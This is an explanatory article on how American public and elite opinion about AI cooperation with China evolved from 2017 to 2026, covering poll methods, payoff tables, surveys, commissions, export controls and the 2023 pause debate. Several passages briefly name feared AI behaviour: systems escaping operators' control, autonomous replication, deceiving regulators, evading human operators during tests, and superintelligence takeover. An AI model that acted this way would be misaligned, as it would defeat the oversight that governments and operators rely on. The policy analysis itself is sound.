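# American public and elite opinion on cooperating with China over AI, 2017 to 2026

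## What cooperation with China over AI can mean, and how opinion on it is measured

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 Americans have disagreed about what follows from that. Some see AI as a contest that one of the two countries will win. Others see it as a danger that both must manage, because an AI system that helps a terrorist build a weapon, or that escapes its operators' control, would threaten people in more than one country. Many people hold both views. Pollsters collect the opinions of voters, while officials, legislators, policy experts, company leaders and prominent commentators, who make up the elite, mostly volunteer theirs.

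"Cooperation" with China over AI can mean setting up an emergency telephone line between Washington and Beijing or agreeing to halt AI development. People who favour the first do not necessarily favour the second, though a headline may describe either view as support for working with China.

### From talks to a verified slowdown

Official talks require the least of the two governments. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats as the precedent for later ones. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the governments scheduled another for November. Talks need not involve bargaining. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want each side to describe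 how it finds and reduces particular dangers, without making its own conduct conditional on the other's.

In Track II dialogues, which run alongside official talks, experts from both countries meet without government authority. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. One nonbinding statement from the series set out "red lines" for AI, including autonomous replication and the deception of regulators.

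A channel for reporting AI incidents adds a permanent line of communication and people to staff it. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The theft and uncontrolled spread of a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) would qualify, but a model's gradual loss of accuracy would not. In their design, each government would notify the other voluntarily and make no enforceable commitment. The channel would therefore be easy to create, but either government could easily ignore it. Calls on the existing Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and again after the 2001 air collision near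 Hainan Island.

Shared safety research brings the two countries' scientists into closer contact, which heightens American worries about helping a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish coordination, or pursuing a common goal independently, from collaboration, or working on it jointly. They see several risks in joint work. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and the rival may gain more from it than the leader does. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can expose secrets. A partner could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification methods and safety protocols may suit rivals best. RAND's more cautious *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that Washington once helped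 Moscow with permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but suggests that with China it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss incident reporting or risk management.

Common testing standards usually begin as an exchange of methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or intentionally evade a human operator's control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A common standard would go further, since both governments would hold their companies to the same test and each would have to know what a pass in the other country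 meant. In early 2024, the China specialist Matt Sheehan said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that probably neither side "fundamentally understands" the other's testing and certification systems.

Human control over nuclear weapons concerns the most dangerous decision either government can take, but promising to keep it may require little of them. Sheehan called the idea "not a huge sacrifice" and valued it as symbolism. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made no formal agreement when they affirmed the principle in 2024, and that each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons. In November 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,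 Bessent says* (2026). The order from least to most demanding is therefore only approximate here.

The top of the scale is clearly a mutual slowdown, in which both countries agree to slow or pause AI development, so each gives up something it would otherwise do. A promise alone would be weak support for such an agreement. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recalls a 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-theft that proved short-lived and unenforceable. This is why there is interest in verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection of data centres can often replace them.

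*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) examines a plan in which the two countries would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's illustrative model, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it cheats after two years. Voluntary cooperation in the model cannot be sustained after month 18.9 unless monitoring gets cheaper or the two sides also commit to verified safety research.

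### Race framing

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticizes the government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

The serious argument behind the slogan is that the first country to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, could take over the world. If that is right, a lead of a few months might permanently decide the outcome, and a slowdown that let China pass could never be undone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) attributes this view to some writers but opposes racing, arguing that the United States might lose, that racing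 could provoke a war, and that humans could lose control of the winning system. Critics writing for Lawfare, a site on national security law, reject the race metaphor, saying that AI competition has no fixed endpoint and that rivals rapidly copy what the leader learns.

Wanting to compete with China is a weaker position than framing AI as a race. In a November 2026 speech, Bessent promoted the new dialogue while telling his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between China and the United States. The White House has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general since September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An official who speaks of limits on "super intelligence" may therefore mean ordinary AI systems.

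### One respondent, four outcomes

A person can consistently reject a unilateral slowdown, in which the United States slows regardless of what China does, and accept a mutual one. For example, a respondent might rank the four possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst: only China slows, both slow, both race, only the United States slows. Gan uses the same ranking for each country and gives the outcomes illustrative values, which assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

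| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | Both slow: 2.5 | Only the US slows: 0.6 |
| **US races** | Only China slows: 3.2 | Both race: 1.0 |

When asked whether the United States should slow down while China races, she says no because 0.6 is less than 1.0, but she says yes to both countries slowing down together because 2.5 is more than 1.0.

The same ranking can also lead her to refuse an agreement, if she doubts that China would keep its word. Let *p* be the chance she gives to Chinese compliance. The agreement is then worth 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) to her, which beats the 1.0 of an open race once *p* passes 21 percent. If she thinks a Chinese lead would be permanent and disastrous, she might score the worst outcome at −5 instead of 0.6. Her ranking stays the same, but she now needs 80 percent confidence before she will accept. People who distrust an agreement may thus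 rank the outcomes the same way as those who want one, and differ only about what China would do or how bad it would be to be cheated. Verification addresses both points by making cheating less likely and giving the United States time to restart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that governments, too, may refuse limits if they cannot trust others to observe them, because restraint by one side alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

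She ranks "only China slows" highest, so she would be tempted to have her own country cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that if a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough, mutual restraint beats even racing ahead alone, and each country wants to slow down if the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and the more familiar ranking in the table a prisoner's dilemma. Respondents with either ranking would answer the two questions above identically, so a poll containing only those questions cannot show which ranking they hold.

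### Four kinds of poll question

Pollsters approach the subject in four ways, and the respondent in the table can look like a different person in each.

Some survey questions measure how important respondents think it is for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. A respondent can answer "very important" without considering what she would give up for that lead, because the question doesn't mention any tradeoff.

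A trade-off question makes people choose between two goods, as the 2026 polls on safety rules and a lead over China did. A respondent's answer depends on whose rules she imagines. Rules for American companies alone move her towards her worst outcome, while rules for both countries move her towards her second best. She may also not think she has to choose. In a 2018 survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found almost no correlation (−0.05) between support for military AI investment to keep up with China and support for cooperation with it.

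Questions about a specific agreement with China measure opinion on cooperation most directly, provided respondents are told what the agreement contains. If verification isn't mentioned, respondents guess whether the parties would comply, and their support may rise or fall with that guess. Questions about general views of China, such as whether it is an enemy, are the least direct measure. Adversaries also make arms control agreements, and a voter who dislikes the Chinese government may want inspectors in China all the more.

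Comparing one kind of poll from 2025 with another kind from 2026 therefore cannot show that people changed their minds, even if the percentages differ widely.

### Panels, wording and the margin of error

To build a random panel, a pollster draws households by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually a list of postal addresses, and invites them to join. An opt-in web panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards. The pollster selects among them to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, then gives extra weight to groups that are still underrepresented. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast, but these adjustments can miss differences that the pollster did not measure. If people who answer surveys online also use AI more than others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education will not remove the effect.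 A steady bias distorts a trend within one panel less than a comparison between two panels.

Wording can distort poll results more than sampling does. A group that wants a treaty might ask whether the two countries should "agree to prevent AI from escaping human control", while a group that opposes one might ask whether American companies should "accept limits that China could secretly break". Each could be describing the same draft agreement, and each could get a majority for its side. Earlier questions about job losses or Chinese spying can also shift the answers, as can naming the president who backs the idea. The best check is a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to read different texts or questions so that researchers can measure the effect of the wording. Without one, readers need the full questionnaire and the sponsor's name to judge the result.

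The margin of error covers only the error that comes from polling a random sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. A change between two such polls includes sampling error from both, so its margin is larger by a factor of √2, or about 4.4 points. A rise in support from 50 to 54 percent may therefore be due to chance. A rise to 55 percent probably is not, although if opinion stayed the same on twenty questions, about one of them should still show a change larger than the margin.

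A change in opinion within a smaller group has to be larger to be distinguished from sampling error. If 300 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans, the margin of error for them is 5.7 points, and a shift among Republicans between two such polls has to exceed 8 points. Weighting usually increases all of these figures. The formula does not strictly apply to opt-in panels, because their samples are not drawn at random. The margin that pollsters report for such polls depends on the assumption that weighting has removed the bias.

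### Observing elite opinion

No comparable measure exists for elite opinion. Most of the evidence consists of open letters, votes, speeches and essays, each with its own defect. A letter shows who signed, but seldom who declined or never saw it. A vote in Congress may combine several questions, and observers can easily mistake a vote for tighter export controls (US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China) for a vote against cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, has said they would not preclude cooperation on AI safety.

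Officials write speeches for an audience. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found Biden's senior officials "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead. When officials change their tone in public, they may therefore be voicing an opinion they already held in private, or trying to influence a negotiation. Company leaders also have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry's biggest players promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Their financial interest does not make them wrong, but ten statements from one campaign are poor evidence that ten people reached the same view independently.

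Expert surveys are the closest to a poll, because researchers put the same question to a defined group and record how many answered. But the question may not be about cooperation. The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite gives forecasts of when AI will outperform people, which don't show what those experts think of a treaty with China.

Unless the group being measured is defined, readers can mistake the number of essays on each side for the number of people on it. Suppose 50 executives favor talks with China and 50 oppose them, but none has said so publicly. If five supporters publish ten essays each the next year and two opponents publish one each, a reader will find 50 essays for talks and two against, though no executive has changed position. Statements by the same person on the same proposal at two dates are stronger evidence of a shift.

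## 2017 to 2022: rivalry becomes the default view

### China's plan and the American reaction

On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national plan for AI. Twelve days later, China specialists published an English version, DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The State Council wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

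The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted it to strengthen national defence. It also acknowledged Chinese weaknesses, including in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and wanted initial AI laws, ethical rules and security assessments by 2025. Americans could find evidence in the document that China was a rival, that it was behind, and that its government had its own worries about AI safety.

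Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and of a Pentagon advisory board, saw China mainly as a rival. At a security conference in November 2017, he summed up Beijing's AI plan by saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The Center for a New American Security (2017), the think tank that hosted him, published the transcript. His summary overstated the 2025 target, which covered only some technologies. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) then presented Beijing's goal as Schmidt's own forecast. But when an audience member asked him about the next five years, he said the two countries might end up level and that he could hardly see China ahead by then.

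Schmidt compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans into founding NASA. To make the United States faster, he wanted a national AI strategy, more money for basic research, and visas for talented foreigners, including Iranians. He didn't propose slowing China down or negotiating with it. Gregory Allen, a fellow at the same think tank, called the speech a "wake-up call" about the technological supremacy the United States had enjoyed since the fall of the Soviet Union.

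Other events also encouraged the view of AI as a rivalry. In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites his remark as typical of growing "arms race" rhetoric. It adds that the Trump administration had dropped its predecessor's work on a broad federal AI policy to focus on military AI and cyber-security.

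Specialists on China were often calmer. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before their government set any targets. They described the state as joining an existing commercial boom and expected some of its goals to be hard to reach.

### The warning about race talk, and the reply

Two Cambridge researchers objected early on to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of the description. In an actual race, developers who fear losing may cut corners on safety, and governments may drift towards conflict. The description alone can do damage, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore looked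 for ways to frame the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at its conference, so researchers were considering the warning from the beginning.

Rendall and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2026. They wrote that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

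Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's plan. Others gave those shifts more weight. Schmidt disliked the term "arms race", since AI is not a weapon, but he considered the rivalry real because he thought AI could make one country's army, companies and economy much more effective than another's. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats the warning that race thinking makes precautions and dialogue less likely, but concedes that an AI race "has long since established itself" in practice.

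The two sides disagree more about how far China's conduct depends on America's than about the dangers of a race. Calmer language in Washington could make both countries safer if China's conduct depends heavily on America's, but it might only leave Americans unprepared if the Chinese government would compete anyway. The second view has some support, because the State Council adopted its competitive goals before Schmidt's speech and Putin's remark. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a later critique, according to which the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction". That claim is hard to maintain about industrial and military competition, which the State Council announced in writing, but more plausible about a race to superintelligence, which was not among the plan's targets.

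In the autumn of 2019 Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, warned in a televised debate that the United States might be losing an AI arms race to China. His warning is a sign that by then the race framing was not limited to one party. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, replied that a practical mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

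### What the public thought in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the question to the public while this argument was going on. Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The pollster YouGov surveyed 2,387 American adults for them between June 6 and 14, 2018, then matched them down to a sample of 2,000 by gender, age, race and education. The weighting also took account of how people had voted in 2016, according to the center's *Methodology*. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to go looking for a striking result afterwards. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so the sample is not random.

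Every respondent first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group read nothing more. Zhang and Dafoe assigned everyone else at random to one of three longer texts:

- The nationalist text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment to keep the United States ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who thought China had "assembled the basic components required for winning the AI arms race".
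- The war-risks text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not understand or could not control, and that a cyber or nuclear conflict could escalate automatically. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI might be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" and also believed that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

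All respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). One was that the United States should "invest more in AI military capabilities" to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". Its examples were research funding and work with technology companies. The other was that the United States should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of such a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Its examples were joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards.

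Average agreement with each statement was about 0.55, roughly halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree". Across the whole sample, 48 percent agreed with investing more and 49 percent with cooperating. The averages in the table exclude people who answered "don't know", who made up 12 to 16 percent of each group.

| Text | People | Invest more: agree / disagree | Average | Cooperate: agree / disagree | Average |
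|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% / 14% | 0.62 | 49% / 16% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 0.54 | 46% / 19% | 0.44 |
| War risks | 493 | 46% / 20% | 0.43 | 50% / 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 0.61 | 51% / 15% | 0.60 |

With about 500 people in each group, two averages have to differ by around 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the war-risks text moved opinion that far from the control group's, and it made people less keen on military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27 percent decrease, meaning that the average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 after they counted each "don't know" as an average answer. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

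Even the war-risks effect could be due to chance. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons with the control group, and if no text had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison looked significant. The common-humanity text contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and changed nothing, so if the war-risks effect is real, Musk's line about a world war probably caused most of it. Those who read the nationalist text were slightly less willing to invest and slightly less willing to cooperate than the control group, though both differences are small enough to be chance.

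### Why people could agree with both

Each statement named a price, but neither asked respondents to choose between the two policies, and many of them evidently saw no need to. Across the whole sample, as GovAI reported, the two answers were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was −0.12 among readers of the war-risks text, who were a little more inclined to see the policies as alternatives, and it stayed between −0.06 and −0.01 in the other three groups. (Zhang and Dafoe also write that 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation favoured more military investment. This is hard to square with a correlation near zero, which implies a share close to the 48 percent in the sample as a whole.)

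Support for both investment and cooperation is coherent, because investment is insurance against a rival who races, while cooperation is the better outcome if it is possible. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 Brookings survey in which support for AI in warfare rose when the question supposed that adversaries were developing it, which is how people who want insurance would answer. The proposed cooperation was also mild, since common safety standards do not stop anyone from buying weapons.

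One less flattering explanation is that people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. More than a fifth of the sample neither agreed nor disagreed with either statement, and few respondents knew much about the rivalry. Zhang and Dafoe asked half of them to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. For American research, 46 percent rated it above average or best in the world, compared with 53 percent for Chinese research, while about a quarter could not answer. Trust may also have played a part, since 49 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public interest, against 30 percent for the civilian government.

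Three quarters of respondents called the arms race very or somewhat important for governments and companies to manage over the next ten years, but respondents gave similar ratings to all twelve other AI problems on the list, from hiring bias to surveillance. On average, they saw a 48 percent chance that the United States and China could cooperate to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and a 40 percent chance that the two could cooperate to prevent abusive surveillance.

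The survey is good baseline evidence that in mid-2018 the public had not settled on rivalry in the way Schmidt's audience was being urged to. It does not show which policy people would have given up if forced to choose, and it did not test a slowdown, a treaty or inspections. Even the control group read about an arms race, so the survey cannot measure how people think about AI when nobody has told them there is a race, which is what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh most wanted to know. It also shows little about party differences, because the 470 Republicans were split into groups of fewer than 120 per text, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Americans' general opinion of China became much more negative over the four years after the survey. Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

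### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it. The commission had 15 members, with Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as vice chair. It influenced legislation before it finished its work. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* reports that lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense authorization act for 2021.

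The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its *Final Report* on March 1, 2021. According to VentureBeat, the commission described China as the first challenger since the Second World War to threaten America's technological dominance, and with it the country's economic and military power. It asked for $40 billion as a "modest down payment" on AI research and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions. The commission wrote of a "race for AI supremacy" but added that it was unlike the space race to the moon. Inside Defense observed that the commission framed most of its findings in terms of competition with China.

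The same commissioners wanted to talk to Beijing. Their chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommends that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press China and Russia for matching statements. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought the promises could still calm a crisis, since a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their nuclear forces has less reason to automate its own. The situation they describe is closer to a trust dilemma, which is easier to solve by talking than the prisoner's dilemma they called it.

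The commissioners also proposed a regular security dialogue with China like the one Washington already held with Moscow. China had resisted the idea for nearly a decade, but its experts had lately taken an active part in Track II dialogues on military AI, which the commissioners took as a hint that Beijing might want official talks. At those talks, American delegates could explain how an unsafe system might start a war by accident and why each side should test its weapons thoroughly. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, outside arms control experts had urged human control over nuclear decisions, automated "tripwires" against unapproved escalation, and talks with China and Russia, and the commissioners adopted all three proposals in some form.

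The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing and using such weapons lawfully. They judged that compliance with arms control for AI weapons could not yet be technically verified, and asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to work on methods that might make verification possible. The most influential American case for competing with China thus included a narrow programme of cooperation that would have required little of the United States.

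### The October 2022 export controls

Until 2022, the usual remedy proposed for Chinese progress was the one Schmidt had suggested in 2017, that the United States advance faster. The Biden administration also tried to slow China's progress. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips, and applied the rules to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. The restrictions covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training large AI models. Officials said that China could use this computing power for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. China's State Council had listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017.

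Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the change three weeks earlier at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The commission had asked for a lead of at least two generations.

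By this point a Republican and a Democratic administration had both treated AI as a contest with China, and Congress had written much of the commission's advice into law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the geopolitical view has dominated debates about AI rules since 2022, and that politicians and companies have used it to resist regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. The view had taken hold some years earlier among people concerned with national security.

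The controls are evidence of how officials saw the rivalry, but poor evidence that those officials had turned against cooperation. Later the same month, the administration did what the commission had asked on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon promised in its periodic Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China did not join in affirming this principle until 2024, when Biden met Xi.

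## 2023 and 2024: warnings of catastrophe and the first official talks

### Two public warnings

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after the export controls. Until then, Americans' worries about China and AI had mostly been about weapons, chips and economic strength. In 2023 prominent scientists and company leaders began warning that AI might destroy humanity no matter who built it. Anyone who took these warnings seriously had to decide what to do about China, which was building AI too.

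The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

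The letter never mentions China. In early 2023 the few companies able to train such a model were American or American-owned, so a pause by all of them would still have been close to a unilateral slowdown by the United States. The letter also doesn't explain how anyone would check on a Chinese laboratory that caught up during the pause.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies the pause letter had addressed. AI professors from Chinese universities also signed.

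The statement was easier to sign than the letter because it named no policy and required nobody to give anything up. But it compared AI with nuclear war, a danger that Washington had managed by negotiating with an adversary. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk from AI would "require global action" of the kind that had reduced the risk of nuclear war. Official language was also changing. The center noted in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier, whereas the administration was now asking for work on "existential risk" in its new research plan.

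### The objection that a pause would help China

Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, opposed the pause within days, "because it will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, also reports that Schmidt thought the dangers might be worse than people were saying. He wanted everybody to meet as soon as possible to discuss "guardrails". He seems to have meant voluntary guidelines that companies would write for themselves, since he thought too few people in government understood the technology.

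Others soon used the same argument against regulation, a milder proposal than a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May that rules might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He signed the extinction statement later that month. A person can consistently hold both views if he thinks AI is dangerous and his own country would handle it better.

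The objection is a conclusive case against a pause only if China would not stop, a lead in AI is decisive, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk a pause would remove. Schmidt and Altman stated only something like the first of these premises.

They had good grounds for it. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it never offered to join a pause. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote a year after the letter that China had been pushing ahead while Americans called for a moratorium. He cited a forecast that Chinese spending on generative AI would grow from 4.6 percent of global AI investment in 2022 to 33 percent in 2027.

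The fullest reply came in June 2023 from three specialists on Chinese AI, including Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) defended regulation, but most of their evidence is also relevant to a pause. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Chinese laboratories relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so a slowdown abroad would probably slow them too, whatever Beijing wanted. Toner and her co-authors found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones. The Chinese government was also restraining its own companies. Rules in effect from January 2023 made them responsible for dispelling "rumors" that their systems helped to spread, and a draft published in April would have required developers to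 verify the accuracy of their training data.

Jeffrey Ding made a similar argument to a Senate committee that September. He testified that American analysts overestimated China's ability to put AI to use, Robert Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post.

This is good evidence that China could not easily have exploited a six-month pause in 2023, but it is not evidence that China would have joined one. It is also dated. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) collects newer estimates of China's lag, including six to twelve months from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead and nearly all of a seven-month one, unless China still depends on American research and slows down too.

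The premise that a lead in AI is decisive was weaker in 2023, at least for the models of that time. A company that stayed six months ahead of GPT-4's rivals could expect more customers, but it had little prospect of controlling the world. The premise is more plausible near superintelligence, and a defender of Schmidt could add that time lost early might not be made up by then.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, questioned the value of winning an AI race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already asked why people who feared catastrophic AI so rarely considered not building it. In May 2023 she wrote in TIME that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because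 he trusts his own footing more than his neighbour's, but a sprint by either could drown them both.

Grace's thin-ice analogy depends on how dangerous AI is. She cited her own survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Those answers concern the total danger, but a decision about a pause depends on how much of that danger the pause would remove. Grace listed this among the factors that determine whether rushing makes sense.

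The third premise is therefore a comparison of two quantities. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of extinction by *r* and raises the chance of Chinese domination by *q*, and someone considers such domination a fraction *d* as bad as extinction. That person should want the pause if *r* is greater than *q* × *d*. If *q* is 10 percentage points and *d* is one third, the pause has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 3.3 points. Someone who thinks a Chinese developer would also be more careless has to subtract the extra danger from *r*, which may leave no reduction in extinction risk.

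The pause letter's sponsors did little to show that *r* was large. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute answered the objection about China by saying that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". The second answer is reasonable for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter called for "at least" six, and the institute admitted that the safeguards it wanted would take longer to arrange. A pause short enough to keep China from catching up would probably have been too short for its purpose, and a longer one would have needed China's cooperation.

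### Kissinger and Allison propose arms control

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison reached that conclusion through different reasoning in "The Path to AI Arms Control," which Foreign Affairs published in October 2023. Kissinger, then 100, had negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union as an adviser to President Richard Nixon. Allison is a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the Cuban missile crisis.

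They accepted the premise that China would not stop. They likened Musk's pause, and proposals to abolish advanced AI or put it under a world authority, to failed schemes from the early nuclear age, which had required great powers to give up some sovereignty. No great power, they argued, had ever renounced a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. But the United States and the Soviet Union had found limits that served them both, and the world had avoided nuclear war for almost eighty years.

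They wanted Washington and Beijing to start talking before AI became embedded in both countries' security systems. Each government would set its own rules at home. Biden and Xi would meet and tell each other how they saw the dangers, then appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes, might follow later.

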